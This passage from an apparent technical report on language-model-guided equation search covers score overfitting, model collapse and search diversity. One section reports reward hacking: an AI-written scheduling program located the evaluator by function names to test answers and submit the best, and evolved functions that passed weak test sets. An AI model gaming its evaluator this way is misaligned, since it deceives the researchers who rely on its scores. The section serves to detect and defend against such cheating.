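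If the search can choose any left-hand side, it can also return identities, which hold for every smooth function, such as (u²)_x = 2u u_x. If the vocabulary includes both (u²)_x and the parts of u u_x, the search can propose this identity as a two-term law, and it will get the highest possible score on every data set. To catch identities, the program can fit each leading candidate to a few smooth functions unrelated to the experiment. A candidate that also fits those perfectly contains no information about the system.

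Requiring u_t on the left would remove most identities and give every R² the same denominator, but it would also exclude equations without a plain u_t term, including some that EqGPT found. When only a few candidates remain, comparing errors in u itself is better, because those errors are comparable across equations of any form. Xu, Zeng and Zhang do this to choose between equations for u_t and equations for u_tt.

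### Why the best of 400 candidates looks better than it is

Suppose a batch contains 400 equally good candidates and each score includes an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest score will be about three standard deviations above its true value, and the top ten scores will be about 2.3 standard deviations too high. Over five rounds, the best of 2,000 candidates will score about 3.4 standard deviations too high on average. The scoring program can be unbiased for every candidate and still overrate the winners, because picking the highest scores favours candidates whose errors raised their scores.

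Real candidates also differ in quality. If quality is normally distributed too, the expected real advantage of a high scorer is

observed advantage × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V_quality and V_error are the variances of true quality and of the error. If the two are equal, half of the winner's lead is luck. Early in a search, candidates differ greatly and most of the lead is real. Later, fine-tuning has made the candidates similar, so luck decides more of the ranking.

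An equation search scores every candidate on the same data, so the errors in the scores are not fully independent. An error that affects all the scores equally does not change the ranking. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the best of 400 equally good candidates is overrated relative to the others by about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about three if the errors were independent.

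If a term happens to fit noise in the data, fine-tuning makes the model generate that term more often, and the next round again scores candidates containing it too highly because it uses the same data. Scoring a candidate repeatedly averages out randomness in the fitting routine, but it cannot reveal that a term fits noise, because the data are the same each time.

A search with plenty of data can use a different portion in each round and rescore the remembered candidates on it. The measurements have to be split before smoothing, and each portion needs its own smoothing network. All of EqGPT's 10,000 evaluation points come from one fitted network, so a new subset of them would contain most of the same errors.

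### Scores from a trained predictor

Least squares measures how well an equation fits the data. When candidates are slow or expensive to measure, researchers often train a predictor to estimate the result instead. In an equation search, a predictor might replace a long simulation of each candidate. Predictors are least reliable for candidates unlike their training examples, and a successful search tends to produce such candidates.

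In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) illustrate this with a two-humped curve. They trained a predictor on data from only half of the range. Outside that half, its predictions kept rising while the true curve fell to zero, so a search for the highest prediction would have ended where the true value was lowest.

Their method builds on *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), which fine-tunes a generator on weighted candidates. Each weight is the probability, according to the predictor, that the candidate reaches the current threshold γ. A predictor that reports its own uncertainty therefore gives less weight to a doubtful candidate than to a reliable one with the same high prediction. The 2019 method adds a second factor:

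weight = [p₀(x) / p_t(x)] × P(score(x) ≥ γ)

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability for the candidate and p_t is the current model's. The ratio shrinks as the candidate becomes more likely under the current model.

The ratio stops the predictor's mistakes from compounding. Suppose the predictor gives one candidate a 90 per cent chance of reaching a fixed threshold and another a 30 per cent chance. Without the ratio, each exact update triples the first candidate's probability relative to the second's, so after five rounds this relative probability has grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. With the ratio, it stays at three times its value in the starting model, however many rounds there are.

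Brookes and colleagues tested their method on fluorescent proteins. They trained the predictors and the starting model on the same 5,000 sequences, all from the dimmest fifth of a real data set, and used a separate statistical model to supply the true fluorescence values. Each run could generate 10,000 sequences. Three methods that ignored the starting model, including a version of the cross-entropy method, found sequences with high predicted fluorescence but much lower true values. Brookes and colleagues' method reached the highest true fluorescence. Because the true values also came from a model, the test is better evidence that the method resists a predictor's errors than that it works on real proteins.

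The ratio helps only if the starting model's usual output resembles the predictor's training examples. It also hinders discovery, because a correct but unusual equation has a low p₀ and keeps a low weight. A search that scores candidates by least squares has no predictor, so the ratio would hinder discovery without any benefit.

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* tested three methods of searching for molecules that score well on a learned predictor. One method used the loop this report describes, fine-tuning a small language model on its own best molecules. Renz and colleagues split each of three sets of molecules in half and trained three similar predictors of whether a molecule acts on a certain protein. One predictor guided the search, a second learned from the same half with a different random seed, and a third learned from the other half. The guiding predictor's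 scores rose throughout, but the scores from the other two lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting peculiarities of the guiding predictor, and advised stopping when the other two scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and found that the predictors disagreed before the search began. The data sets had between 667 and 842 molecules, few of them active. In one set, the held-out molecules that the guiding predictor scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the predictor trained on the other half of the data. The gap between the predictors' scores during the search was no larger than this initial disagreement would produce. On two tasks where the predictors agreed at the start, their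 scores stayed close throughout.

This is a good reason to measure the predictors' disagreement on ordinary examples before blaming the search. But even when all the predictors agreed, the fine-tuned language model produced molecules that no chemist would consider as drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues treat the quality of the molecules as a largely separate problem. Several predictors trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a candidate is sound.

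### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Recent discovery systems that write computer programs give clearer examples of overfitting the score. Several use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite the best programs found so far. The models' weights stay fixed, so a trick for exploiting the score spreads through the stored programs instead of through fine-tuning.

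In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of evaluator was critical. Some evaluators checked a condition only at separate points. If a function must be positive everywhere, for example, the search can find one that is positive at every tested point but negative in between.

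*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry. The search was for a function that keeps decreasing as a procedure removes the singular points of a shape step by step, which would show that the procedure ends. In the first few runs, some of the functions relied on inputs that only tracked how many steps had passed. Bérczi removed these inputs and tested that identical inputs always gave identical outputs.

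Another problem was that the test cases were too weak. Whenever a function passed too easily, Bérczi added harder cases. One function had no violations on 71 cases, but a conjecture based on it had counterexamples. Bérczi extended the set to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve then found a new function that passed them all. The paper rightly presents the resulting statements as conjectures, since the earlier function had also passed every case in its test set.

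Programs can also exploit the evaluator directly. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which a language model had to write an algorithm for scheduling work in the cloud. One program searched the list of running functions for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner" so that it could try several answers on the evaluator and submit the best. Genuine programs scored about 0.01, while programs that cheated typically scored above 0.015. The researchers found the trick by reading the programs and then discarded every result above 0.015. This cutoff is crude because it would also discard a real breakthrough and keep any cheating program with a lower score.

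*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a more direct safeguard, in which a separate AI agent reads the code of each program that passes the evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. The search does not build on programs that the agent flags. In a loop that fine-tunes, this inspection has to happen before training. Once the model has been trained on an elite set that contains a cheat, deleting the cheat does not undo its effect on the weights, so the search has to return to the weights from before that round.

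EqGPT cannot tamper with its evaluator in this way because it writes only equations. Identities, ambiguous data and smoothing errors can still inflate its score. They can also inflate the score of a language model that writes equations as Python code, and that code can interfere with the evaluator as well. It should therefore run where it cannot reach the scoring program or the withheld data.

A score can be faulty without involving a trick, because researchers may leave out constraints when they write it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts usually began with a clear objective but spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise leaves the mathematician to ensure that the score reflects the intended problem. Researchers should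 therefore expect to revise the score after the first runs, and to restart from the original model when they do.

### Checks before accepting an equation

The travelling-wave equation u_t + 5u_x = 0, found from a single KdV soliton, is a useful test of these checks because it is wrong but passes most of them.

One test for overfitting is to **withhold part of the measurements from the loop** before smoothing and calculate the elite set's fit to them after every round. If the search score rises while the withheld score stays flat or falls, the model is fitting noise. Withholding a continuous block, such as the last fifth of the recording, is a stricter test than withholding scattered points, because the search has already used those points' close neighbours. This check cannot detect a mistake that affects both parts of the data equally. For example, the travelling-wave equation found from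 part of a soliton's data also fits the rest perfectly. Choosing among many equations by their withheld scores also reintroduces selection on noise, so a final portion of the data should stay unused until only one equation is left to test.

**Holding out whole experiments** can reveal that an equation depends on the starting conditions of the experiments used to find it. The test is much stronger if the coefficients stay fixed. With c fixed at 5, the travelling-wave equation predicts changes five times too large for a soliton of speed 1. If the researcher refits c, the equation passes again, but this shows only that its structure is flexible enough to fit the new experiment. For the breaking-wave equation, Xu and colleagues could run the search on nine of their twelve experiments and test the result on the other three. Even this would not reveal a dependence on something that all twelve share,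 such as the tank.

**Forward simulation** means solving the equation forward in time from a measured state, as in the test of the breaking-wave equation, and comparing the result with later measurements. This can expose errors that hardly affect the fit but grow over time. For example, a noisy fit can give a weak diffusion term the wrong sign, as in u_t = −0.01u_xx. R² may change only slightly, but a ripple sin 50x then grows by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion, in one unit of time. Xu, Zeng and Zhang mention that an equation from their earlier work on particles carried by fluid had a small fitting error, but its redundant terms seriously hindered its numerical solution.

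Simulation cannot distinguish between two equations that share the observed solution. The travelling-wave equation, for example, reproduces its soliton exactly. In a chaotic system, even a simulation of the correct equation soon departs from the measurements, because tiny errors in the starting state grow. For such systems, the comparison should cover a short period or use statistical properties of the motion.

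Repeating the search with different random choices shows whether the result depended on luck in generating candidates. Each repeat should also retrain the smoothing network, since runs that share one also share its errors. Refitting the final structure on different windows of the data takes little extra computation and can reveal redundant terms. If every run returns the same equation, the search is finding high scores reliably, but the score may still be wrong, as it would be for data from a single soliton, where every good run would return the travelling-wave equation.

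**Dimensional analysis.** All the terms in a physical equation must have the same units. If the coefficients can have any units, every structure passes this check, including the travelling-wave equation with c in metres per second. The check becomes useful when the researcher has to explain where each coefficient's units come from. EqGPT does not perform this check. Xu and colleagues say that the system ensures dimensional consistency, but they mean only that it excludes tokens with irrelevant variables.

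Converting the breaking-wave equation back to metres and seconds turns the coefficients of η_x, η_xxx and (η²)_xxx into c₁λ/T, c₂λ³/T and c₃λ²/T, where λ is the initial wavelength and T the wave period. The units are consistent, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are pure numbers. If the equation is a general law, these numbers should be constant or depend only on other pure numbers, such as the ratio of a wave's height to its length. Plotting the coefficients from the twelve experiments against that ratio could reveal such a rule.

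**Near-equal rivals.** The search should report the best few distinct structures, not just the winner. EqGPT can list them from its final round. If two scores differ by less than scores typically change between repeat runs, the data are not enough to choose between the structures. A large gap is not conclusive either, because part of it may come from the length penalty. For the soliton, the travelling-wave equation scores 0.035 higher than KdV, although both have an R² of 1. A useful next step is an experiment for which the rivals predict different results. Here the researcher could make a soliton twice as tall. KdV predicts that it will move twice as fast, while the travelling-wave equation predicts the same speed as before. The list can contain only structures the model has generated, so it is worth saving every scored candidate from every round.

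Someone who knows the subject should read the elite set in each round, before fine-tuning. With ten short equations, this takes a few minutes. A reader can spot an identity, the same odd term in every candidate, or a leading equation with no time derivative in a problem about change. Bérczi also logged how and where each function failed, which helped to reveal when a perfect score came from weak tests. Readers are less likely to catch errors that look reasonable. For example, most physicists would accept a travelling-wave equation for a travelling wave. Readers may also reject a term because it is unfamiliar, and many might have wrongly struck out (η²)_xxx. If an equation contains an unfamiliar term, the reader should therefore test it further rather than delete it.

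## Detecting and preventing early narrowing of the search

Scoring can only select equations that the model generates. A search narrows early when its candidates become alike before the correct structure has appeared. This can happen because the starting model rarely generates that structure, because of chance in the first elite sets, or because each round of training makes the current best candidates more common. Larger batches and elite sets reduce the effect of chance but do little about the feedback from training, so it helps to find out which cause is responsible.

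### Structures that the starting model rarely writes

Suppose the starting model gives the correct structure a probability of 1 in 10,000. If that probability never changes, the chance that the structure appears at least once among EqGPT's 2,000 candidates is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 18 per cent

Reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 candidates. At EqGPT's speed, that means 75 rounds and at most 40 minutes. A longer search can therefore make up for a bias of this size, but not for a probability of 1 in a billion or a term missing from the vocabulary.

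An autoregressive model assigns an exact probability to any formula, so a researcher can measure the bias before the search begins. The researcher takes a few known equations from neighbouring fields that were not in the training text and, for each one, adds up the probabilities of all the ways to write it. Burgers' equation can be written in twelve ways, because its three terms can come in six orders and the two factors of u u_x in two. If the totals are typically below one in a million, improving the starting model will help more than adjusting the search settings.

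Even an untrained model has biases. In *Improving exploration in policy gradient search*, Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021) studied the system from *Deep symbolic regression*, whose network starts with no knowledge of equations. Such a network can start by giving equal probability to two-argument operations, one-argument operations, and variables or constants. Each token then fills one place in the formula and opens two, one or no new places respectively, so the number of places still to fill does not fall on average, and the expected length of a formula is infinite. Landajuela and colleagues found that the vast majority of formulas reached the maximum length allowed. They corrected this with a "soft length prior", which makes variables less likely while a formula is short and two-argument operations less likely once it is long.

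### Chance in the first elite sets

Now suppose that all candidates have the same score, and that each round refits the model fully to 10 candidates drawn at random from its own output. Two draws from the new model copy the same one of the ten with probability 1/10. Otherwise they copy two different ones, which differ as often as two draws from the old model did. If D is the chance that two draws differ, then on average

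D_new = (1 − 1/10) × D_old

D therefore falls by a tenth each round, so after five rounds it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of its original value.

A small learning rate greatly slows the narrowing. In a partial update, only a share δ of the new distribution comes from the elite set. Two draws can copy the same elite candidate only if both come from that share, so for an elite set of μ candidates the factor becomes 1 − δ²/μ.

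| δ | Elite set | Loss per round | D left after 5 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.4% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.08% | 99.6% | 96% |

Biologists call this process genetic drift, and Szita and Lőrincz described it as a "trapped random walk". Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, derive the matching result for models that make a separate yes-or-no choice at each position. A choice with no effect on the score becomes permanently fixed after a number of rounds proportional to μ/δ². Cutting δ from 1 to 0.2 therefore gives the search 25 times as many rounds before this happens, and enlarging the elite set from 10 to 50 gives it five times as many.

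The calculation applies roughly to any choice that doesn't affect selection at the time. In the wind example, whether a term for just one of the two forces survives the first few rounds depends mostly on luck and the length penalty. The calculation is not a forecast for EqGPT, because EqGPT's candidates have different scores and its elite set carries over between rounds.

Terms that help only in combination with others are also the hard case in theory. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018), a survey, reports results by Shapiro on how many samples a search needs to avoid drift. The number grows roughly as √n when each of n choices adds separately to the score, but exponentially when only one exact combination scores at all. Most equations lie between these two cases. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) mentions problems that these algorithms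 solve despite drift, but also warns that drift can cause drastic losses in performance.

### Training on the model's own output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of loss in models trained on text from earlier models, without selecting the good outputs. Rare outputs disappear first, because a finite sample often contains none of them. If the list of possible outputs is finite and each model fits its sample exactly, the process always ends with a model that produces a single output. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting probability. Without selection, the structure that began at 1 in 10,000 would take over in one run in 10,000.

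Real networks add two more errors. They may be unable to represent the distribution, and training may not find the best fit. These errors can create false outputs as well as remove true ones. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on a standard set of articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. Later generations produced more of the sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never produce. When each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text by searching for likely continuations, which itself narrows the output, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drift.

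Selection changes where the process ends. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which someone repeatedly picks one of K outputs, with a preference for higher rewards, and the model trains on the picks. Let A be the average of e^r over the model's outputs, where r is the reward, and let V be the variance of e^r and M its largest value. Then

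A_new ≥ A_old + ((K − 1)/K) · V/M

As in reward-weighted regression, each round's gain in average score depends on the variance of the scores, which shrinks to zero as the average approaches its maximum. The loop improves by losing variety, so even unlimited samples would not prevent the loss.

The proof assumes unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution. If the starting model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the final model produces only those outputs, in their original proportions. In theory, it would therefore still write both u_t = −3u and u_t = −3u_x, which fit u = e^(x−3t) perfectly. With elite sets of ten, drift would eventually remove one of them, and a researcher would have no hint that the data also fit another equation.

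Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on a model that generates small photographs, keeping 2,500 of every 50,000 images. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever of the ten classes it chose. This reward favours no class explicitly, but the images still became more and more unevenly distributed across the classes because the classifier is surer about some than others.

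Noise makes candidates with high-order derivatives fit worse, so repeatedly fine-tuning on the best-scoring candidates can make a term like the third derivative u_xxx rarer in every round, even when it belongs in the equation.

### When lost variety matters

An image generator that loses nine out of ten classes has failed, but the same loss in an equation search wastes only some computing time once the correct structure has been recorded. The loop is also meant to narrow the search somewhat, so that it stops generating candidates with hopeless structures.

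Losing one necessary term before the correct structure has appeared is enough to ruin the search. Narrowing can also do damage later if the score does not single out the correct equation. With data from a single KdV soliton, for example, a search that settles on the travelling-wave equation may never generate the KdV equation, leaving the researcher with no alternative to test against data from a second soliton. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that, because validation is often noisy and expensive, a scientist is better off with several good, distinct hypotheses than with a single winner.

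### Signs of narrowing

The simplest measure of diversity is the share of distinct structures in a batch. The program should put the terms of each candidate in a standard order before counting, or it may count reordered copies of Burgers' equation as different structures. The share also tends to fall as the batch grows, because repeats become more common. D, the chance that two candidates drawn from the model have different structures, does not depend on batch size.

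Both measures need a batch generated without the random tokens that Xu and colleagues mix in, because those tokens can hide a collapse. Even if EqGPT's network had converged on a single formula as long as Burgers' equation, most formulas in the batch would contain at least one randomly chosen token, so the batch would look varied.

**Entropy**, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. It is zero when the model always picks the same token. Landajuela and colleagues plotted entropy for each position in the formula and found that it fell towards zero at the first token early in training, while later tokens stayed more varied. They call this "early commitment". In their notation the first token is the operation at the top of the tree, so fixing it rules out every formula with a different top operation. Averaging entropy over all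 positions can hide this. EqGPT can write terms in any order, so low entropy at its first token may mean only that the network has learned to write them in a particular order.

**The age of the elite set** is the number of rounds since its members entered. If the model were never retrained and no two candidates had the same score, each of the ten best so far would be equally likely to have come from any round. On average, five of the ten would be new in round 2, about three in round 3 and two in round 5. If fewer are new, the retrained model may be finding good candidates less often than the starting model would have. But the number also falls when the model repeats earlier candidates, or when the search has already found the best equation, which nothing can displace.

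**Independent runs** help to tell these cases apart. If several runs end on different structures with different scores, the lower-scoring runs missed a better structure, and chance probably decided which ones did. If all the runs end on the same structure, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a bias in the starting model or the score could have led them all to the same wrong structure. A run from a different starting model, or a quick search by genetic programming, would test for bias in the starting model.

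Tracking the probability of known equations unrelated to the current problem also takes almost no compute. If the fine-tuned model gives a typical handbook equation a thousandth of the probability that the starting model gave it, the network has lost much of what it had learned. Restoring earlier weights is then more useful than running more rounds.

### Entropy bonuses and original data

An entropy bonus adds the model's entropy to the quantity that training maximises. Because the early tokens lose their variety first, Landajuela and colleagues gave them more weight:

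bonus = Σ γ^(i−1) × (entropy of token i)

With γ = 0.7, the eighth token counts 8 per cent as much as the first. Tests of this weighting used the twelve Nguyen formulas, with 100 runs for each.

| Method | Exact recovery | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 593 |
| More weight on early tokens | 86.0% | 546 |
| Equal weights and length prior | 84.0% | 516 |
| Both changes | 88.4% | 429 |

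The two changes together cut the number of steps by more than a quarter, but the gain in recovery was modest. Tuning may explain part of that gain, because the methods with weighted tokens used the best of 25 settings and the others used the best of five.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two kinds of entropy bonus on language models. Both raised entropy, but neither improved final performance. The paper concludes that entropy is useful for diagnosis but that raising it is not enough. The position-weighted bonus may have done better because it preserved variety in the choices that rule out most of the search space, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Both studies used reinforcement learning, so neither directly shows how an entropy bonus would affect training on an elite set.

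Mixing original data into each round gives a stronger guarantee. If a share w of the training examples comes from the starting model and the new model fits the mixture exactly, every candidate keeps at least w times its starting probability, however many rounds follow. With w at one half, the structure that began at 1 in 10,000 cannot fall below 1 in 20,000. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than it started. In their photograph experiment, a mixture with two-thirds real images kept the proportions of the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

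There is also a proven limit on how far the whole distribution can move from the starting model, but it applies only if the picks, each the best of K candidates, make up less than 1/K of the training data. EqGPT's first selection is about as severe as picking the best of 40, so its picks would have to make up less than 2.5 per cent of the examples. That is too few to steer a search, so the simpler guarantee is the useful one here.

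EqGPT could use a mixture by adding ten random handbook equations to the ten elite ones at each fine-tuning round. This preserves old terms but cannot supply new ones, and will not correct a bad score. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when the selection was deliberately misleading. The original data need not be a random sample. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) calculates which reference data to use, and how much, to steer the loop towards a chosen outcome. An equation search could use this idea to give extra weight to rare terms.

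Using random tokens, as in EqGPT, also keeps it possible to generate every valid term, and restarting from the original weights each round, as in ReST-EM, prevents the network's loss of variety from accumulating. Repeating the whole search helps only when a run fails by chance. If a single run has a 40 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, three runs have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. None of the runs will find a structure that the starting model cannot generate.

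### Selecting for difference

Another approach is to choose an elite set whose members differ from one another. The program goes down the ranking and skips any candidate that is too similar to those already accepted. Wang and colleagues use this rule to choose which molecules to report, accepting a molecule only if its average similarity to the earlier choices is below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

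For equations, similarity could be the number of terms two structures share, divided by the number of distinct terms across the two. Burgers' equation and a version with a useless u_xxx share three terms out of four, for a similarity of 0.75, so a limit of 0.7 would let only one of them into the elite set. But a slightly wrong equation may rank above the correct one and keep it out. The rule should therefore decide only what the model trains on, while a separate list keeps the best candidates regardless of similarity. Nobody seems to have compared an EqGPT-style loop with and without such a rule.

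### EvoDiverse: two populations with controlled exchange

The most detailed recent evidence on variety comes from Wang and colleagues' system, EvoDiverse. It uses a frozen language model, so any narrowing comes from the choice of earlier candidates to show the model, not from changes in its weights. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary searches of this kind lost variety on a wide range of problems.

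EvoDiverse keeps two populations of candidate programs. The "cold" one favours candidates with low errors, and the "hot" one chooses more evenly. The language model also samples more freely for the hot population. Every five iterations, the program proposes exchanges between the two. If the hot candidate has the lower error, the exchange always goes ahead. Otherwise its probability is

(cold error / hot error)^s

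where s starts at about 2. A hot candidate with twice the error of its cold partner then has a 25 per cent chance of moving, and one with ten times the error has a 1 per cent chance. The program adjusts s during the search so that it accepts about 30 per cent of proposals. The idea comes from parallel tempering, a method that physicists use to stop simulations from getting stuck.

Wang and colleagues tested EvoDiverse on LLM-SRBench with two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5. Each search could evaluate up to 1,000 programs. The table gives the share of problems, averaged over the two models, on which the best equation predicted the test points to within 10 per cent.

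| Field | One hot population | Two isolated populations | EvoDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 30.1% | 28.3% | 40.8% |
| Biology | 10.4% | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| Chemistry | 50.6% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Materials science | 69.4% | 69.9% | 80.3% |

EvoDiverse did best in every field with the same number of evaluations. But these results measure fit, not exact recovery, and the two can differ widely on LLM-SRBench. Variety rose by only 4 to 14 per cent compared with the isolated populations. The measure of variety compares the programs' code, so it can count one equation written in two programming styles as two different ideas.

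The rule for exchanges mattered more than having two populations. On the physics problems with DeepSeek-V3.2, isolated populations succeeded on 33.3 per cent, populations that accepted every proposed exchange on 34.6 per cent, and EvoDiverse on 41.6 per cent. The rule is also easy to get wrong. On 24 biology problems, EvoDiverse succeeded on 25 per cent when it compared errors by their ratio, as in the formula above, but on only 4.2 per cent when it compared them by their difference, below the 12.5 per cent for isolated populations. Errors in one search can range from 10 down to 10⁻⁸, so their difference is either very large or close to zero.

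A separate test shows a drawback of dividing a search. The task was to write a program that places 26 circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method could again evaluate 1,000 programs.

| Method | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 |
| Two isolated populations | 2.411 |
| Two populations with frequent free migration | 2.425 |
| Two populations that accept every proposed exchange | 2.451 |
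| EvoDiverse | 2.546 |

All three simpler ways of using two populations did worse than a single population. When the populations were isolated, one contributed none of the 100 best programs, so half the evaluations were wasted. With free migration, the two populations became almost identical. Wang and colleagues give one figure per method here and don't report how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

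Nobody has shown that the same exchange helps when the model's weights change. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of fine-tuning on variety to future work. A version for EqGPT would need two copies of the network, each with its own elite set, because separate elite sets can't protect variety if they all train the same weights. Priority queue training has this weakness because its 32 queues all train one network. The hot copy could train with a smaller δ and select candidates less strictly, and the two copies could exchange a few elite candidates after each round.

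For a search as short as EqGPT's, it makes sense to start with a larger elite set, some handbook equations in every round of fine-tuning, and several independent runs. A second population is worth the extra work if those runs still end on different structures.

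## Choosing between retraining and genetic programming

A retrained model stores the results of a search in its weights, so it can gradually lose a useful term without anyone noticing. Genetic programming, the older method and still the most common one for equation searches, keeps its results as a population of complete formulas that anyone can read.

### One mutation and one recombination

Genetic programming starts with random formulas, stored as trees, and scores them all. To choose a parent, it draws a few formulas at random and takes the best one (tournament selection). It then either alters a copy of the parent (mutation) or swaps parts between two parents (recombination, or crossover). The offspring replace some of the old formulas, and the cycle repeats.

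Suppose the program is looking for the right-hand side of Burgers' equation, and a separate routine fits the coefficients. One formula in the population is u_x + u_xx, a tree with a plus sign at the top and a term on each branch. A mutation copies this tree and inserts a multiplication above u_x, with u as the other argument. The new formula is u u_x + u_xx, which has the correct structure.

Recombination can reach the same equation from two faulty parents, u u_x + u and u_x + u_xx. The program swaps the branch u in the first parent with the branch u_xx in the second. One child is then u u_x + u_xx. The other, u_x + u, has neither parent's useful term and will probably lose its tournaments.

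Other mutations change an operator, delete a branch or grow a random new one. Formulas tend to become longer over the generations, a problem called bloat. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* describes one remedy, hoist mutation, which replaces a branch with a smaller part of itself.

### What PySR adds

Many recent papers use PySR as their example of genetic programming. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes this open-source package and how it differs from the basic method.

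PySR keeps 40 populations of 1,000 formulas. They evolve separately and occasionally exchange good formulas, so one early success cannot immediately take over the whole search. Within a population, new formulas replace the oldest ones, not the worst. A formula's lineage therefore survives only if it keeps winning tournaments, which further slows any takeover. PySR also accepts some harmful mutations, often at the start of each cycle and rarely at the end.

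After a long series of mutations, PySR simplifies the formulas and fits their constants with a standard optimiser. It delays the simplification because a pointless formula can be a step towards a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one more mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

PySR outputs a front, a list of the most accurate formula found at each length. EqGPT instead fixes the trade-off between accuracy and length in advance through α₀. On a front, the contaminant equation would appear both with and without its weak diffusion term, and the researcher could see how much accuracy the extra term adds. To keep searching at all lengths, PySR penalises lengths that are currently common in the population.

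PySR has no built-in support for differential equations. A researcher can still supply u, u_x and u_xx as input columns and u_t as the target, using derivatives from a smoothing network like EqGPT's. This fixes the left-hand side of the equation before the search begins.

### Where the two searches differ

Genetic programming carries whole formulas from one round to the next, sometimes with their fitted constants. In PyOperon, another genetic programming package, offspring inherit their parents' constants, whereas the constants in a network's candidate usually have to be fitted from scratch. A network retains only tendencies between rounds, such as how often u_xx follows a plus sign. It can apply a tendency to a formula unlike any it has generated before, but it has no mechanism for keeping a good formula and changing one symbol.

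In genetic programming, researchers supply prior knowledge by choosing the operators, setting constraints and adding formulas to the first population. A generative model can also learn from a handbook which terms tend to occur together, but producing each candidate takes more computation because the network has to compute probabilities for every token. PySR spends most of its time evaluating formulas and applies 300,000 mutations to each population between fits of the constants, while EqGPT generates 2,000 candidates in an entire run.

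When genetic programming fails, the population often consists of variants of one wrong formula, and small changes to them cannot produce a formula with a different form. A retrained model more often fails because it stops generating a term that the correct equation contains.

The wind example shows both methods at their best and worst. The eastward acceleration of the air is

f v − p_x/ρ

where f is the strength of the Coriolis effect, v the northward wind, p_x the slope of the pressure and ρ the density. Each force alone explains only about 1 per cent of the variation. Suppose the starting model learned from equations for the ocean, which usually treat density as constant here. It has often seen f v and p_x together, so perhaps one in 100 of its candidates is f v − p_x.

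The score gives genetic programming almost no guidance in finding that pair. With ten variables and four operators, a random three-symbol formula is f × v about once in 200 attempts. A random insertion then adds p_x correctly about once in 60 attempts. Finding the pair therefore takes about 12,000 attempts, which is practical for PySR but not for a search that needs a minute to score each formula.

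The division by ρ reverses the advantage. If the forces are ten times as large as the acceleration and density varies by 3 per cent, f v − p_x explains about 91 per cent of the variation, so it will dominate either search. In the tree f × v − p_x, a mutation that inserts an operator has five possible places, four operators, two operand orders and ten variables, so one such mutation in 400 produces p_x/ρ.

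The model has to write the whole formula again and add a division that its training text hardly ever contained. If it would do so once in 10,000 attempts at the start, five partial updates with δ = 0.2 on elite sets without that division cut the rate to about one in 30,000. (EqGPT's random tokens act as a kind of mutation and reduce this handicap.)

### Tests with equal budgets

*Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding* (Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison on formulas. It allows every method 2 million candidates and reports how often each one exactly recovered the Nguyen formulas over 100 runs. Of the methods compared, priority queue training is the closest to EqGPT's loop, though its network started untrained.

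| Formula | Priority queue training | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|
| x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 93% | 100% |
| sin(x²) cos(x) − 1 | 73% | 45% |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 41% | 0% |
| √x | 21% | 5% |
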